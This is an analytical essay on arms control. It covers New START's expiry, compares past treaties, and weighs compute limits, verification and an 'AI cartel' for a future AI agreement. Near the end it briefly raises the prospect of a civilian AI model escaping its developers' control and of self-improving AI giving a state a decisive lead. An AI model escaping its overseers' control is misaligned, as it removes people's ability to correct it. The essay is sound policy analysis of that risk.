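### New START, 2011–2026

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010 to keep their nuclear forces predictable after an earlier treaty had expired. The new treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Inspectors from each country could check the other's bases.

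The treaty's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, though its limits remained for years afterward. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and stopped exchanging data. Both countries said they would still keep to the limits, probably because neither yet saw much to gain by exceeding them.

Meanwhile, American officials had come to worry about China, which the treaty didn't cover. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), the State Department's Thomas DiNanno called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026" and complained that this one left out Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia blamed the United States. Its envoy in Geneva told the state outlet Sputnik, in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), that Washington wanted to maintain its nuclear capability. The treaty allowed only one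 extension, which the two sides had used in 2021, so it would have expired on 5 February 2026 even if they had still trusted each other. But they could have kept the limits informally, as Putin had offered to do.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way and that Washington still wanted a better agreement that included China.

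China has little reason to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons. It has just over 600 warheads, while the other two are each thought to have more than 5,000 (Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)). Equal limits would either let China build thousands more or require enormous American and Russian cuts. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, Trump said China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for its restraint. Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That omission could be a small opening, but the presidents set no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration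 (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

### What helps an agreement outlive its motive

| Feature | Naval treaties | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Montreal Protocol | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent motives | Several, but the same events weakened them | Few | Health, trade, later climate | Few |
| Limits that members can revise | At conferences, if all agree | By amendment, usually needing Senate approval | By vote for chemicals already covered | Only with a new agreement |
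| Gains that stop on leaving | Limits on rivals' ships and bases | Limits on the rival's defences | Trade and, for poorer members, money | Limits, plus inspections until 2020 |
| Early detection of cheating | Poor, since members reported their own tonnage | Good for large sites | Good enough for a slow danger | Good until 2020 |
| Institutions that want to continue | No permanent body | A small joint commission | Panels, a fund, officials, companies | A small joint commission |

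The Montreal Protocol has the best record of the four cases and the most of these features, but it addressed the easiest problem, because companies found affordable substitutes for CFCs. Four cases can suggest how each feature might work, but they can't show how much each contributed.

Having several motives helps only if the same event can't remove them all. Suppose an agreement has three motives, each with a 50% chance of fading within ten years, and any one of them is enough to sustain it. If they fade independently, the chance that at least one survives is 87.5%. If a single event would remove all three, the chance is 50%, the same as with one motive. The Depression changed how governments saw the cost of warships and also helped Japanese nationalists who cared little for the peace. Governments that now want an AI agreement because they fear both losing control and falling behind could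 lose both motives at once if they became convinced that AI was safe and that theirs was the best.

Revisable limits let members respond to new facts without abandoning the agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the members can tighten limits on chemicals already covered if majorities of both richer and poorer countries agree. The change then binds every member without new ratification. Members have always reached consensus instead, perhaps partly because holdouts know they could lose a vote. The United States and China are very unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI, so each would probably have a veto.

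Benefits of membership do most to keep states in an agreement when they continue year after year and stop if a member leaves. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes the same point about rewards for not attacking a rival. A single delivery of chips for signing an AI agreement would do little to keep a state in it, but a state that received chips every year would lose that supply if it left.

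Early detection helps only if somebody then acts. Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving the naval treaties, and the United States still reacted slowly. Institutions can help because a permanent staff can prepare a response before ministers are paying attention. But institutions that support an agreement can also lose influence. In Japan, opponents of the treaties within the navy gradually sidelined the supporters, so by 1936 few people inside the government had a stake in keeping the treaties.

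### A fixed computing limit or a yearly review?

An AI agreement would need revision much sooner than a naval one. Suppose two states ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and better methods each year cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third. A fixed limit would then allow steadily more capable models. The states could hold capability roughly steady by reviewing the limit every year and dividing it by three each time.

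The draft also lets anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. The last column shows how long 16 of them would take to reach the revised limit, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Years since signing | Capability allowed by the fixed limit, as computation at signing | Limit after yearly review (operations) | Time for 16 unmonitored chips to reach the revised limit |
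|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7 days |

The yearly review is clearly better than the fixed limit at holding back capability. After five years, the fixed limit would allow a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. The Washington Treaty called for a conference on technical change after eight years, and at this pace the factor would by then be 6,561.

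But the review gradually makes the limit harder to enforce. By the third year, someone with 16 legal, uninspected chips could break the limit in about two months. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, which would bring inspectors into universities and ordinary companies. As methods improve, a review can keep the limit relevant for some years but not forever.

The states would also have to agree on how fast methods were improving. If methods improved by a factor of three a year, but one government would accept only a factor of two, then after four years the limit would allow about five times as much as the states had intended.

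A disagreement would matter less if the treaty had a sensible default. If the old limit stays until both sides accept a new one, the state that benefits from delay can keep arguing. That state would have to persuade the other if the limit instead fell by two-thirds each year unless both agreed otherwise. Governments might find such a rule easier to accept at the start, before they know which of them it will hurt.

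### Does arms control suit AI at all?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, commissioned by Perry World House and RAND, the editors report that contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control suits advanced AI badly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspections would expose military and business secrets. An inspector at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learns little about a country's conventional forces or its other industries.

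This argument is strongest against limits on how states use AI. It is weaker against a limit on large training runs, because an inspector might only need to know how much computation a data centre had performed, and specially designed chips might report that without revealing the model. Vaynman and Volpe also think AI lacks the physical choke points of nuclear technology, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress despite American chip controls. But few companies can make the most advanced chips, so Vaynman and Volpe may underestimate how much states could control if the United States and China cooperated.

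Their alternative, the AI cartel, would make military systems recognisable. Members might mark them with a digital watermark, keep them on separate networks, and require them to explain their decisions in terms people can follow. They would audit one another and give military AI only to allies that adopted the same rules.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments have created such distinctions before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed space rockets and nuclear missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. Outsiders could then easily tell them apart, although nobody had made the change for that reason. The example is encouraging, but a watermark would give an AI system's owner no advantage like the protection of a silo, and a government could remove it or leave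 it out of a secret system.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between the companies that developed the technology and one between the two superpowers. Private ownership need not prevent an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe note that American chemical companies stood to lose up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of markets under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they had good reason to take part. Timber companies join certification schemes because some buyers pay more for certified wood. Governments buy a lot of AI and could offer similar rewards. But an AI company that stopped making more capable models would have no obvious substitute to sell, whereas DuPont could give up CFCs and sell the same customers something else.

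A cartel might also survive a change of motive. Vaynman and Volpe cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They say it began as a way to keep competition fair among exporters of nuclear equipment and later turned to preventing the spread of weapons. Most histories trace the group to India's nuclear test of 1974, so fear of proliferation was probably a motive from the beginning. Either way, commercial and security interests supported the same rules. The group also barred India from sensitive technology until 2008, and an AI cartel with separate rules for outsiders could cause resentment, as the naval ratio did in Japan.

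A cartel would do little to address the fear of losing control. A civilian model could escape its developers' control without any rule on military systems being broken. At most, the requirement that military AI be explainable might help commanders keep effective control.

Vaynman and Volpe also say that a cartel could work only if secret advantages were small and brief, and if being first to build AGI did not let a state eliminate its rivals. Those conditions may fail if AI can improve its own successors. The naval powers never faced this problem, because battleships could not help design better battleships. Seven years passed between Japan's notice that it was leaving the treaties and Yamato's entry into service in December 1941. A state that left an AI agreement with its chips intact might need only months to pull ahead. Its rival would therefore want a longer notice period, but a state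 that expected a decisive advantage would be unlikely to wait for that period to end.
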